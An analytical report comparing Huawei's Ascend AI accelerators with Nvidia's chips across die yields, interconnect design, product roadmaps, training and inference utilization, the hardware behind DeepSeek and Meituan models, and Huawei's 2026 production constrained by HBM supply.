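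Huawei had a good reason to use small dies. Defects fall more or less at random across a wafer, the disk of silicon on which a factory prints many dies at once, and a single defect can ruin a die. If *D* is the number of defects per square millimeter and *A* is the area of a die, the share of good dies (the yield) is roughly

yield = e^(−*D* × *A*).

Epoch AI illustrates this with a 137-square-millimeter Huawei phone chip, assuming that 70% of those made work. At the same defect rate, about 35% of 400-square-millimeter dies would work, but only 18% of dies the size of the 910C's, about 665 square millimeters. A wafer would supply more than three times as many working 400-square-millimeter dies as 910C-sized ones. Each smaller die would have only two-thirds of the TPP of a 910C die, but the wafer would still supply more than twice as much computing power.

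One of McGuire's main pieces of evidence is that the 950 has a lower TPP than the 910C, so Huawei's best chip was due to get worse in 2026. He suggests that SMIC might be struggling to make powerful chips. The yield calculation partly supports him, since a company with TSMC's yields would have less reason to shrink its dies. But Huawei may get more total computing power by making weaker chips. The 950 is also faster than the 910C for a lab that works in FP8, a format the older chip doesn't support. And Huawei used some of the 950's limited area for circuits that handle programs the way Nvidia's chips do, which should make CUDA code easier to adapt.

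Memory is the other weak point. Huawei cannot get enough HBM for all its chips, so it sells the same logic dies with two kinds of memory. Xu presented the 950PR's memory as a low-cost form of HBM that suits prefill and recommendation systems. Epoch AI thinks it is probably something closer to the memory in phones and laptops rather than HBM, partly because a purported photograph shows the memory modules too far from the logic dies to be HBM. The 950PR has the same memory capacity as the 910C but half the bandwidth. On paper it is closer to Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000, a Blackwell card with graphics memory, than to a B300. Lower bandwidth matters less for prefill than for decode, for which Huawei is keeping its scarce HBM.

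### Joining more chips together

Epoch AI considers Huawei most competitive in large systems. The previous section put the CloudMatrix 384 at nearly 1.8 times the arithmetic speed of an Nvidia rack, but that comparison used B200s and 16-bit formats. Smaller formats are less favorable to Huawei. The CloudMatrix's 384 Ascend 910Cs peak at about 290 PFLOPS in 16 bits and run no faster in FP8 or FP4, while a rack of 72 B300s reaches about 320 PFLOPS in FP8 and 970 in FP4. The CloudMatrix still has far more memory, 49 terabytes against 21, and about twice the total memory bandwidth, but it fills 16 racks to Nvidia's one.

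The network between the chips also matters. In a non-blocking network, all the chips can send data to any of the others at full speed at the same time. Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell rack has such a network, and each chip can send 900 gigabytes a second. Between racks, the rate falls to about 100 gigabytes a second per chip, so programmers try to keep the heaviest communication within a rack. Huawei's CloudMatrix network is also non-blocking and connects 384 chips, each of which can send 400 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's links are therefore more than twice as fast for work that fits on 72 chips, but Huawei's are about four times as fast for work that has to spread over 200 or 300.

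Huawei's next design, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is far larger. Xu said it would have 8,192 Ascend 950DTs in 160 cabinets, cover 1,000 square meters and reach 8,000 PFLOPS in FP8. He said it would have 56.8 times as many processors as Nvidia's upcoming NVL144 system and 6.7 times its computing power. The name NVL144 counted dies, and Nvidia now calls the same Rubin system an NVL72 because it has 72 chips of two dies each. Huawei's machine would therefore have about 114 times as many chips for 6.7 times the computing power, so by Huawei's own comparison one Rubin chip has the computing power of about 17 Ascend 950DTs.

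A non-blocking network for 8,192 chips would need a huge number of switches and optical links, which use power, take up space and sometimes fail. Epoch AI says that Huawei cannot build one at this scale. Instead, 64 chips in the SuperPoD share a rack, 16 racks form a group of 1,024 chips, and another layer of switches joins eight groups. Neighboring chips have fast, direct connections, while data for a distant chip must pass through links that many others are using. Huawei's figure of 2 terabytes a second per chip, which probably adds both directions together, describes how fast a chip can exchange data with the network, not how fast data can reach the far side of the machine. The most useful number would be the bisection bandwidth, the rate at which one half of the machine can send data to the other, but Huawei hasn't published it.

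Work suffers least when programmers can divide it so that most heavy traffic stays local, or when it involves mainly small messages. Epoch AI's example is a mixture-of-experts model, which consists of many sub-networks called experts and sends each token to only a few of them. If the operator spreads the experts over hundreds of chips, each chip holds and runs fewer of them, so a weak chip with limited memory matters less. The chips exchange many very small messages, so the bandwidth of each link matters less than how quickly a chip can send and receive them. Work that repeatedly moves large amounts of data between distant parts of the machine would suffer most.

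Huawei argues that large systems also keep chips busier during training. It says that communication takes more than 40% of training time in conventional clusters, and that in its simulations a 100,000-chip cluster built from 4,000-chip systems had 2.75 times the utilization of one built from eight-chip servers (杨, 2026, *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲*). These figures are hard to reconcile. Eliminating communication that takes 40% of the time would raise utilization by a factor of only 1.67. A factor of 2.75 would require communication to have taken at least 64% of the time, unless the larger systems also removed other delays. Another Huawei executive gave a more modest improvement at the same conference, from 20% to 35% (李, 2026, *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达*).

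Huawei has also scaled back its plans. The Atlas 950 it exhibited in July 2026 had 1,024 chips, according to *华为全联接大会* (董, 2026), although the full 8,192-chip version was due by the end of the year. Xu had promised a successor with 15,488 Ascend 960s, but the Atlas 960 that Huawei announced in September 2026 holds at most 4,096, up from an existing maximum of 1,024, according to Xinhua's *中 화웨이, 차세대 AI 컴퓨팅 인프라 '성텅960슈퍼팟' 공개* (2026). Because the 960DT is twice as fast as the 950DT, the new system matches the total computing speed of the 8,192-chip design with half as many chips to connect. That may make it more practical, since Nvidia had trouble manufacturing even its 72-chip Blackwell racks.

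All these systems use a lot of electricity because of their size. Blablová and Rahman put a 910C at 700 watts and a B300 at 1,200, so the chips in a CloudMatrix draw about 270 kilowatts and those in a B300 rack about 86. For the same amount of arithmetic, the Ascends use about twice as much power as the Nvidia chips when both run in 16-bit formats, and about 3.5 times as much if the Nvidia chips run in FP8. Both estimates fit the range of two to four times that Bruegel cites.

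Those figures leave out the network, which can also use a lot of power. Copper cables work only over short distances, so a system that fills many cabinets needs optical links, each with parts that turn electrical signals into light. Huawei (2026) said that new optical components in the Atlas 960 replace 48,000 conventional modules and save more than 550 kilowatts. That is about 134 watts for each of the 4,096 chips, or nearly a fifth of what a 910C uses. The older optical links would have used a lot of power at this scale, and Huawei can reduce that without a better chip factory.

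### Two roadmaps, and Huawei's new dates

In September 2025, Xu presented a roadmap and promised a new generation of Ascend chips every year, each with twice the computing power of the last. The Ascend 960 was planned for the fourth quarter of 2027 with 4 PFLOPS in FP4, and the 970 for a year later with 8 PFLOPS. Nvidia's Rubin reaches about 35 PFLOPS in FP4 and reads 22 terabytes a second from memory.

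Using Huawei's original dates, Epoch AI estimated that Ascends would remain three to four years behind Nvidia's chips until at least 2030. It expected the gap in peak speed to grow from about seven times in 2026 to 17.5 times in 2027, because Rubin would be competing with the 950 for most of that year. McGuire had estimated a gap of seventeen times for the second half of 2027. Epoch AI also expected the 970 to be the first Ascend to come close to the B200, about four years after the B200 came out.

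In September 2026 Huawei brought the 960 forward and split it into two chips. Reuters' *China's Huawei Sets 2027 Launch For New AI Chips As it Targets Nvidia* (2026) put the launch of the 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and that of the 960PR in the third. The 960DT is three quarters ahead of the old schedule and has 288 gigabytes of memory, as 李 reported. The 960PR is only one quarter early, but its FP4 speed of 8 PFLOPS is what Xu had planned for the 970.

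| Level of performance | Nvidia | Huawei's plan in 2025 | Huawei's plan in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2 PFLOPS in FP8 | H100, 2022 | 960, late 2027 | 960DT, early 2027 |
| At least 8 TB/s of memory bandwidth | B200, late 2024 | 960, late 2027 | 960DT, early 2027 |
| About 8 PFLOPS in FP4 | B200, late 2024 | 970, late 2028 | 960PR, third quarter of 2027 |

If Huawei keeps to the new dates, Rubin would be nearly nine times as fast as the 960DT in FP4 early in 2027 and a little over four times as fast as the 960PR from the third quarter, so the gap would not reach 17.5 times that year. Huawei would come close to the B200's FP4 speed in just under three years instead of four, and its lag in memory bandwidth would be a little over two years. In FP8, though, the 960DT would only match the H100, more than four years after Nvidia began shipping it. Three to four years is still a reasonable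 summary of Huawei's lag in arithmetic, but it is now too long for memory.

The new dates matter most for the H200. McGuire expected Huawei to have nothing better than it until the 960 in late 2027, with wide availability only in 2028. The 960DT has a TPP of 16,000, about the same as the H200's 15,840, and twice the H200's memory bandwidth. On paper, the best chip China can buy from Nvidia under license could lose its advantage in the first half of 2027. Chinese labs might still want H200s after that if Huawei can make only a small number of 960DTs.

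The dates in Huawei's new roadmap are for when the chips will be ready, which may be months before customers can get many of them, although the 950PR did enter mass production on schedule in early 2026. The 960PR's 8 PFLOPS is an FP4 figure, and FP8 performance may not improve as much. Epoch AI expects the 960 to use the same N+3 process as the 950, so the extra speed would have to come mainly from larger dies, more dies in each chip, or circuits specialized for small formats. Larger dies have lower yields. Adding more dies makes assembly harder, and one failure can waste all the parts in the package.

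Nvidia may widen the gap again in 2028. Its Feynman chips, due that year, will reportedly use a 1.6-nanometer-class process from TSMC and stack at least two layers of logic. Epoch AI estimates that this would fit more than 500 million transistors above each square millimeter, against 137 million for the Ascend 970. TSMC also plans much larger packages, which would let Nvidia put more of those stacks side by side. Huawei says its chips' computing power will keep doubling with the 970 in 2028 and the 980 in 2029, but SMIC's next process offers only about 20% more density, so most of the gain would again have to come from packaging. Nvidia's dates can slip too, and its largest Rubin Ultra racks will reportedly not arrive until 2028.

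### Building upward

For the longer term, Huawei is relying on a technique it calls LogicFolding, which divides a circuit between two thin layers of silicon and bonds them face to face, with copper pads on each layer joined directly. This fits more transistors into the same area without shrinking them. It also shortens some connections, because signals can cross between layers instead of traveling across the chip. Huawei aims to match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometer process in 2031 while using much older printing machines, but Epoch AI expects the resulting chips to use more power, have lower yields and cost more than true 1.4-nanometer chips.

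Huawei is starting with phone chips. It reports that its folded 2026 Kirin chip is 54% denser and can either use 41% less power at equal performance or reach a 13% higher peak clock speed. An AI chip is much harder to fold, partly because its heat must escape through the stack. A phone chip gives off perhaps 10 watts, while an Ascend gives off hundreds. Yield is an even bigger obstacle, because both layers have to work. At the defect rate in the earlier example, about half of two-layer phone chips would work, but only about 1% of two-layer chips made from 800-square-millimeter dies. Huawei could raise the yield by using small dies or testing dies before bonding them, but it doesn't plan to use LogicFolding in an Ascend until 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to stack logic in Feynman.

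The technique could matter a good deal to the comparison over ten years, because it avoids the limit that has held SMIC back. Chinese companies have long experience assembling and packaging chips, and most of the machines for bonding two layers fall outside US export controls. But the controls cover some of the tools Huawei would need to improve yields and add a third layer, which Epoch AI thinks the 2031 target requires.

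## What labs get out of Ascend chips in practice

A lab never gets a chip's full peak speed. How much it gets depends on software, the links between chips and how often something breaks. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 suggest that Ascend users lose more of the peak than Nvidia users do, which would mean that comparing the chips on paper overstates Huawei's relative performance. They also suggest that a lab with enough skilled engineers can recover most of the difference.

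### How software costs speed

Before a chip can run a model, software has to break the model's code into kernels, small programs that each perform one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a paper from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, reports a recording of a single training step of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion weights, on Ascend 910Cs. The step took about 206,000 kernel launches. Matrix multiplications kept the chips' arithmetic units almost fully busy. About a quarter of the computing time went to the kernels for sparse attention, which lets DeepSeek's models use only selected parts of a long text. These kernels left the arithmetic units mostly idle while data moved in and out of memory.

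The team sped up the step by rewriting kernels. One function had run as a chain of small kernels that repeatedly wrote intermediate results to memory and read them back. Replacing the chain with a single kernel cut the time from 1.48 seconds to 0.17. On Nvidia's chips, a compiler can often merge small kernels automatically while the program runs. Yu (2026), in *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, found no such compiler for serving models on Ascends. The AI models that now write kernels also have more trouble with Huawei's chips, which *SLAI T-Rex* attributes partly to their having had much more CUDA code to learn from.

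Communication between chips also wastes time. Before the Shenzhen team tuned its software, communication made up 52% of the time the chips spent running kernels. A good communication library (HCCL for Huawei, NCCL for Nvidia) moves data quickly, and a good training program keeps the chips calculating while the data moves.

Long training runs must also survive hardware failures. If each chip fails once in five years, a run on 10,000 chips will have five or six failures a day. After each one, the lab has to find the fault and restart from the last saved copy of the weights.

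All of this takes engineers, and few customers can expect as much help from Huawei as the Chinese company iFlytek got. iFlytek began working with Huawei in 2023 to train its language models on Ascends. Huawei assigned several hundred people, and at the peak more than a thousand engineers were working at iFlytek's headquarters, according to 数智前线's *美团跑通国产算力万亿模型，探索始于2023年* (2026).

### Measuring utilization

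Labs calculate utilization, or MFU, from the number of tokens a training run processes each second. For a model that uses *N* weights per token,

MFU = (6 × *N* × tokens per second) ÷ (number of chips × peak operations per second per chip).

Suppose two labs each have 10,000 chips with the Ascend 950's peak speed in FP8, and both do the training run described earlier, with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens. The first lab reaches 40% of the peak speed and finishes in 17 days. The second reaches 25% and needs 28 days. To finish in 17 days, the second lab would have to buy another 6,000 chips.

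Many training programs save memory by throwing away intermediate results and calculating them again later, but MFU counts only the first calculation. Papers also differ in how they treat attention and interruptions, so a difference of a few points between them means little. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, reports 21% for steady pre-training on Nvidia's B300s, but an average of 18% when it includes the slow steps after restarts.

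### How fast Ascends train

*Pangu Ultra MoE* (May 2025), an early benchmark from Huawei's own Pangu team, reports training a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion weights on about 6,000 Ascends at 30.0% MFU, up from 18.9% in a baseline on 4,000. The team had simulated about 10,000 model designs and picked one that suited the chips. Customers training their own models may therefore get a good deal less out of the chips than Huawei's engineers did.

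*HyperParallel-FSDP* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) tested a new system for dividing a model among Ascends. Most of the team works for Huawei, and the rest are at Zhejiang University. For *ForgeTrain* (He, Chen and colleagues, September 2026), researchers from Tsinghua University, two other universities and the AI company ModelBest had AI coding agents write training software from scratch, with a separate program for each combination of model and chip. Automatic tests rejected any version that trained the model incorrectly or missed its speed target.

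| Source | Model | Chips | MFU with baseline software | MFU after improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pangu Ultra MoE* | 718 billion weights, mixture of experts | About 6,000 Ascends (baseline: 4,000) | 18.9% | 30.0% |
| *SLAI T-Rex* | 1.6 trillion weights, mixture of experts | Ascend 910Cs | 11.7% | 34.2% |
| Sun and colleagues | 7 billion weights | 64 Ascend 910Cs | 35.7% | 48.0% |
| Sun and colleagues | 505 billion weights, mixture of experts | 384 Ascend 910Cs | No baseline | 19.1% |
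| He and colleagues | 1 billion weights | 2 Ascend 910s | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| He and colleagues | 1 billion weights | 2 H100s | 48.5% | 50.8% |
| He and colleagues | 16 billion weights, mixture of experts | H100s | 23.5% | 27.6% |

The fairest comparison in the table is the model with 1 billion weights, because He and colleagues trained it on both makers' chips and counted its operations in the same way. The Ascends' utilization was 17% lower than the H100s' with the standard software for each chip, and 9% lower with AI-written software. The chips' specifications imply that an H200 would train a model in FP8 twice as fast as an Ascend 950. If the same utilization gaps applied, it would be 2.2 to 2.4 times as fast. So for this small job, the hardware mattered much more than the software.

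A test with two chips can't show how thousands perform together. In a separate test on 32 Ascends, the standard software reached only 33.6% on the same model and the AI-written software 37.0%. Large mixture-of-experts models do worse because the chips must constantly send tokens to experts on other chips. In the run with 505 billion weights, the Ascends spent 31% of each step waiting for communication. While computing, they averaged only about 29% of peak, partly because they recalculated results for 47 of the model's 51 layers to save memory.

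Nvidia's chips are also hard to use fully with such models, as the 16-billion-weight model shows. Beam's developers got 21% from B300s, close to the 19.1% that Sun and colleagues got from 910Cs. But 21% of a B300's 16-bit peak is about 470 trillion operations a second, 3.5 times the roughly 135 trillion that each 910C delivered.

Software made the biggest difference in the Shenzhen team's work on V4-Pro. The team started with a published recipe that reached 11.7% and ended at 34.2%, equivalent to having almost three times as many chips. An Ascend user who only runs the published recipe may therefore conclude that the chips are terrible, even though a specialist team can get respectable results from them. The gap may narrow as coding agents do more of the work. In He and colleagues' experiments, agents needed three to five rounds of changes to beat the standard software on Ascends and roughly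 twelve to twenty on H100s, which suggests that Huawei's software had more easy improvements left.

### Serving models on Ascends

Yu, a researcher at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, gives the most detailed account of what goes wrong when an ordinary customer uses Ascend chips. In a field study dated July 2026, Yu set up two services on one machine with 16 Ascend 910s. One used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to grade other models' answers to questions about values and safety. The other ran a version of V4-Flash that could also read images. Both used vLLM-Ascend, which adapts a popular free program for serving models to run on Huawei's chips.

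Neither service worked until Yu had made twelve changes to the adaptation's source code. Some faults stopped the program from starting, and others appeared only when it received a real request. The worst fault occurred when Yu split the image model into two stages across the chips. The program merged data that should have stayed separate and produced corrupted output without reporting an error. Yu also had to turn off several features meant to increase speed because they caused crashes or inconsistent results.

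Under sustained load, the chips sometimes crashed the service by trying to read memory addresses that didn't exist. The error messages were too obscure for Yu to find the cause, so a separate program checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it when it failed. Speed was disappointing too. Total output peaked with about four simultaneous streams of requests. With six, each stream ran at about a fifth of its earlier speed while dozens of requests waited.

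Yu blames an immature compiler and kernel library for the crashes, the slow startup and the low limit on traffic. But most of the twelve repairs were needed because Huawei's developers had tested features one at a time, while Yu was using several together. Both services eventually gave correct results, and Yu concludes that the engineering costs more than the hardware.

The study is good evidence of how much trouble a small team can have with Ascend chips, but weak evidence of how much slower they are than Nvidia's. Yu didn't run the same services on Nvidia's chips, tested only one version of the software on one machine, and chose models that used the software's least mature features. Some of the faults have probably been fixed since.

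DeepSeek's engineers have had more success. On September 30, 2026, the company released Ascend support for its own kernel libraries, including those for matrix multiplication, attention and communication between experts. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, tested an Ascend 950PR and examined the code. They describe Huawei's software as "already mature and well developed," which differs sharply from Yu's account, partly because they examined a newer chip and code written by some of the best kernel programmers in China. In December DeepSeek also released the code it uses in production to run V4.1 Flash on Ascends, as reported in TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Other companies can now start from that code, at least if they run similar models.

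Direct speed comparisons are scarce. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* reports that a 910C delivered about 60% of an H100's inference performance in earlier tests by DeepSeek. According to the chips' specifications, the 910C has about 38% of the H100's computing speed if the H100 runs in FP8, and 97% of its memory bandwidth. A mix of prefill and decode should therefore give a result of roughly 60%, so the tests don't suggest a large additional loss from software.

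### DeepSeek's models and the chips behind them

People who doubt that Ascends can train frontier models often cite DeepSeek's R2, the planned successor to R1. Tom's Hardware summarizes reports from August 2025 that DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run on Ascends, even with Huawei's engineers on site. DeepSeek reportedly blamed unstable performance, slow links between chips and gaps in Huawei's CANN software, then went back to Nvidia's chips for training and kept the Ascends for inference.

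Huawei had reported its own large training run only three months earlier. Both accounts could be true, since Huawei had picked a model to suit its chips and knew the software better than anyone. DeepSeek's experience with R2 is still serious evidence against the Ascend chips of 2025, because DeepSeek had every reason to want them to work and had Huawei's help. But this was one company working on one model, and the software has changed a lot since then.

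DeepSeek's next major model, V4, is harder to interpret. The company released it in April 2026 in two versions, Flash and the larger Pro, and people cite it as proof both that China no longer needs Nvidia and that it still does. DeepSeek says in V4's technical report that it validated one method on both Nvidia and Ascend chips, but this doesn't show that it trained the model on both. Huawei went further and said that its chips were used for part of V4-Flash's training, which could mean anything from a short final stage to a large share of pre-training.

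The most specific allegation came from a senior Trump administration official, who told Reuters in February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwells, according to The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*. The official said the chips were believed to be in Inner Mongolia and that DeepSeek would probably remove signs of American hardware before the release, but gave no technical evidence. The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* had also reported that DeepSeek was using several thousand Blackwells.

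*Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published by Unemployment Labs in November 2026, offers technical evidence of which chips were used to train AI models. A training run begins by filling the weights with random numbers, and on an Nvidia chip the pattern of those numbers depends on how many processor cores the chip has. Training changes the weights but leaves traces of their starting values. Unemployment Labs recovered these traces from published models and searched for the combination of chip and settings that would reproduce them. The results matched the developer's own statement for all 24 models whose hardware was already public.

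Both versions of V4 matched Blackwells. This is strong evidence that DeepSeek created the initial weights on those chips. DeepSeek probably trained them there too, though a lab could create weights on one machine and train them on another. The match is also consistent with Huawei's account, because DeepSeek could have started V4-Flash on Blackwells and moved a later stage to Ascends. The most plausible reading is that DeepSeek did most or all of the pre-training on Nvidia's chips and some later work on Flash on Ascends.

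In June 2026 a group led by Huawei announced that it had post-trained V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*, called this a leap but noted that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training. The group updated every weight in the model, which is much harder than adding a small set of new weights, as many cheaper methods do. The announcement gave no figures for speed or efficiency, but one of Huawei's partners, the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, published some in July in its *SLAI T-Rex* report.

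None of this shows where DeepSeek pre-trained V4-Pro. DeepSeek published the finished weights, so anyone with enough chips could download them and continue training on different hardware. Continued training is also a much smaller job than pre-training. In one stability test, the Shenzhen team trained V4-Flash for 800 steps without a failure on 128 Ascend processors (probably 64 chips, since each processor had half a 910C's memory). That run covered at most 840 million tokens, while V4-Pro's pre-training data contained more than 32 trillion, about 38,000 times as many. Faults that occur once every several weeks would rarely appear in such a short run.

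### Models trained wholly on Chinese chips

Chinese companies have trained some models entirely on Ascends, including Huawei's Pangu Ultra MoE and iFlytek's Spark language models. Z.ai reported the same for its image generator, GLM-Image. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* surveyed the 4,000 most downloaded open models and found that Z.ai was the only notable lab whose own documents recorded training on Ascends. But an image generator is weak evidence about frontier language models, and the newest GLM models that Unemployment Labs could read matched Nvidia's older Hopper chips. Z.ai thus seems to have trained on Ascends where it could and kept using Nvidia's chips for its main language models.

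LongCat-2.0 is much better evidence. Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company, released this language model on June 30, 2026. Its 1.6 trillion weights made it the biggest Chinese model trained on domestic chips, according to *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips* (Shen, 2026). Meituan says it pre-trained the model from scratch on more than 50,000 Chinese chips in a little over a month. The run covered 35 trillion tokens, and Meituan never had to go back to an earlier copy of the weights. Meituan didn't name the chips, but 数智前线 learned that they were Ascends, and Meituan's account mentions Huawei's communication library. Unemployment Labs found no trace of Nvidia in the weights.

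The run took years of preparation. Meituan began working with Chinese chips in 2023 and had to write many kernels itself. Nvidia's customers can usually get these ready-made, according to 数智前线. *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布* (杨, 2026) reports that Meituan's engineers cut the daily failure rate by more than 70% and raised utilization by a factor of 1.5.

Meituan didn't publish its utilization, but its other figures allow an estimate. LongCat-2.0 uses about 48 billion weights per token, and the cluster processed about 1 trillion tokens a day:

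6 × (48 × 10⁹) × 10¹² ÷ 86,400 ≈ 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations a second.

This works out to about 67 trillion operations a second for each of the 50,000 chips. If the chips were 910Cs, they ran at about 9% of their 16-bit peak. If Meituan counted each 910C as two chips, as some Ascend papers do, the figure rises to about 18%, close to what Sun and colleagues measured for a large model. About 11,000 H100s running at 30% of their 16-bit peak could have done the job in the same time. LongCat-2.0 shows that a Chinese company can pre-train a very large model on Chinese chips, but doing so took tens of thousands of them.

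### Inference, post-training and pre-training

Ascends are already a practical, if inconvenient, substitute for Nvidia's chips in inference. DeepSeek uses them in production, and an inference service can tolerate failures that would disrupt a large training run, because one machine can restart while others handle its requests. Any lab that moves inference to Ascends also frees its Nvidia chips for training. The two kinds of chip are therefore partly complementary, since more Ascends can speed up a lab's research even if it never trains on them.

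Post-training also works on Ascends, at least for supervised training, in which the model learns from prepared examples. The Shenzhen team reached 34% utilization, which is a good rate. Reinforcement learning is harder to judge because the published work on V4 didn't include it. A lab could split reinforcement learning between the two kinds of chips, generating the model's attempts on Ascends and updating its weights on Nvidia's.

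American chips still help most with frontier pre-training. Until June 2026, no Chinese company outside Huawei was known to have pre-trained a model of this size on Chinese chips. Meituan has now done so, but it needed three years of preparation and more than 50,000 chips. DeepSeek appears to have chosen Blackwells for V4 even though it had strong political reasons to use Ascends. A lab in a hurry would probably make the same choice today if it could get the chips.

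DeepSeek may choose differently for V5. In November 2026 the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily reported that the company planned to train the model on Ascends, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) adds that the Ascend 950 would be the main training chip. If the run succeeds, it will be hard to argue that Huawei's software is the reason leading Chinese labs stay on Nvidia's chips. The labs would still need tens of thousands of Ascends for a single large run, at LongCat's rate of work per chip.

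## How many chips Huawei can make

Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, according to Epoch AI's median estimate, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips. Each Ascend is also much slower, so Huawei's chips will have less than 4% of the total computing power of Nvidia's. The main limit on Huawei's production is the supply of fast memory, and much of the memory it has used in 2026 still came from abroad.

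### From wafer to finished chip

SMIC makes the logic dies for Huawei's Ascend chips. A memory company makes the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by producing dies on separate wafers, thinning them, running wiring vertically through them and stacking them eight or twelve high. A packaging company then joins the stacks to the logic dies. Epoch AI assumes it takes five months to get from starting a memory wafer to finishing a chip.

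Some of the product is lost at every stage. If each layer of an eight-high memory stack bonds correctly 98% of the time, 15% of the stacks fail. Epoch AI assumes that packaging then ruins another 20% of chips.

A rough calculation suggests that the supply of logic dies does not limit Huawei's output. A standard wafer has room for about 140 of the 950's 400-square-millimeter dies. At the 35% yield in the earlier example, about 50 work, enough for 25 chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.07 million 950s in 2026, which would take about 43,000 wafers, or 3,600 a month. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) conservatively puts SMIC's capacity for advanced chips at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. It estimates that SMIC could supply dies for more than 5 million 910Cs that year if there were enough HBM to go with them.

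China's negotiators seem to have seen the problem the same way. According to Patel and colleagues, they asked Washington during trade talks in 2025 to relax its controls on HBM, but did not ask it to restore access to TSMC or allow sales of better printing machines.

Whether SMIC has capacity to spare is disputed. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) calls that capacity a more immediate constraint on replacing Nvidia than chip design. It may also be smaller than Patel and colleagues thought. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC wants to increase advanced production fivefold, to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies a starting point of about 20,000. Huawei's 950s would then take up nearly a fifth of SMIC's advanced lines, which also make phone chips and rival companies' AI chips. If Epoch AI is right that the 950PR contains no HBM, an HBM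 shortage can't be limiting its production, though a shortage of wafers, packaging or ordinary memory may be.

### The foreign parts in Huawei's 2025 output

In 2025, Huawei relied largely on parts it had obtained from abroad. Patel and colleagues estimate that TSMC made more than 2.9 million Ascend dies for Huawei, in violation of US export controls. Epoch AI says Huawei bought them through a shell company and estimates that it spent about $500 million. Each 910C needs two dies, so 2.9 million dies would be enough for at most 1.45 million 910Cs.

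The memory came mainly from Samsung. On December 2, 2024, BIS announced controls on HBM, with full compliance required by the end of the month. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 11.4 million stacks to China in all, including 7 million between the announcement and the compliance deadline. With shipments from other suppliers, China built up about 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs at eight stacks per chip. Epoch AI's data on the world HBM market show a matching jump in the last quarter of 2024, when about 38% of supply went to buyers that its model of known chips could not account for.

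Three estimates of Huawei's 2025 output are unusually close. Patel and colleagues forecast 805,000 Ascends, including 653,000 910Cs, and Epoch AI later estimated 800,000. The market researcher IDC counted about 812,000 shipped, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market*. The US Commerce Department's June 2025 figure of 200,000 was far too low, unless it covered only chips made with Chinese dies.

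Epoch AI works out how much of the stockpile was left for 2026 as follows:

1. The 13 million stacks held 16 gigabytes each, or 208 million gigabytes in total. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of this, about 166 million.
2. By the end of 2025 Huawei had put about 97 million gigabytes into finished chips. With one package in five failing, it had used up about 122 million.
3. The remaining 45 million gigabytes would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs, again allowing for failures.
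4. Huawei also used smuggled memory in 2025, which saved enough of the stockpile for another 150,000. That makes 430,000.

The last step, estimating the amount of smuggled memory, is the weakest. Epoch AI infers the amount from unexplained jumps in two distributors' revenue and calls the result highly speculative.

### The estimate for 2026

Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out during 2026. It bases its estimate for that year on the memory available for each kind of chip.

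| Chip | Number | Source of memory | H100-equivalents each | Total H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably made in China | 0.5 | 375,000 |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 0.8 | 344,000 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 0.5 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 0.5 | 40,000 |
| All | 1,500,000 | | | About 880,000 |

The table rounds the 910C's conversion rate up from 0.76, which adds less than 20,000 to the total.

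Nvidia's 5.9 million chips provide as much computing power as 23 million H100s, or about 3.9 H100s per chip. Huawei makes a quarter as many chips, each with less than a sixth of the computing power, so its total is 3.8% of Nvidia's. Even at the ends of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges most favorable to Huawei, the figure is only 6%.

The total of 1.5 million matches the number Huawei expected to ship, according to the Wall Street Journal. But half of the total is based on Huawei's reported plan for the 950PR, so the two figures are not independent. The 950DT estimate is the least certain part. On November 25, Downing (2026) wrote in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume and that Huawei had not named the source of its HBM. If none of the 240,000 chips that need Chinese HBM arrived in 2026, Huawei's share would fall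 to about 3.3%.

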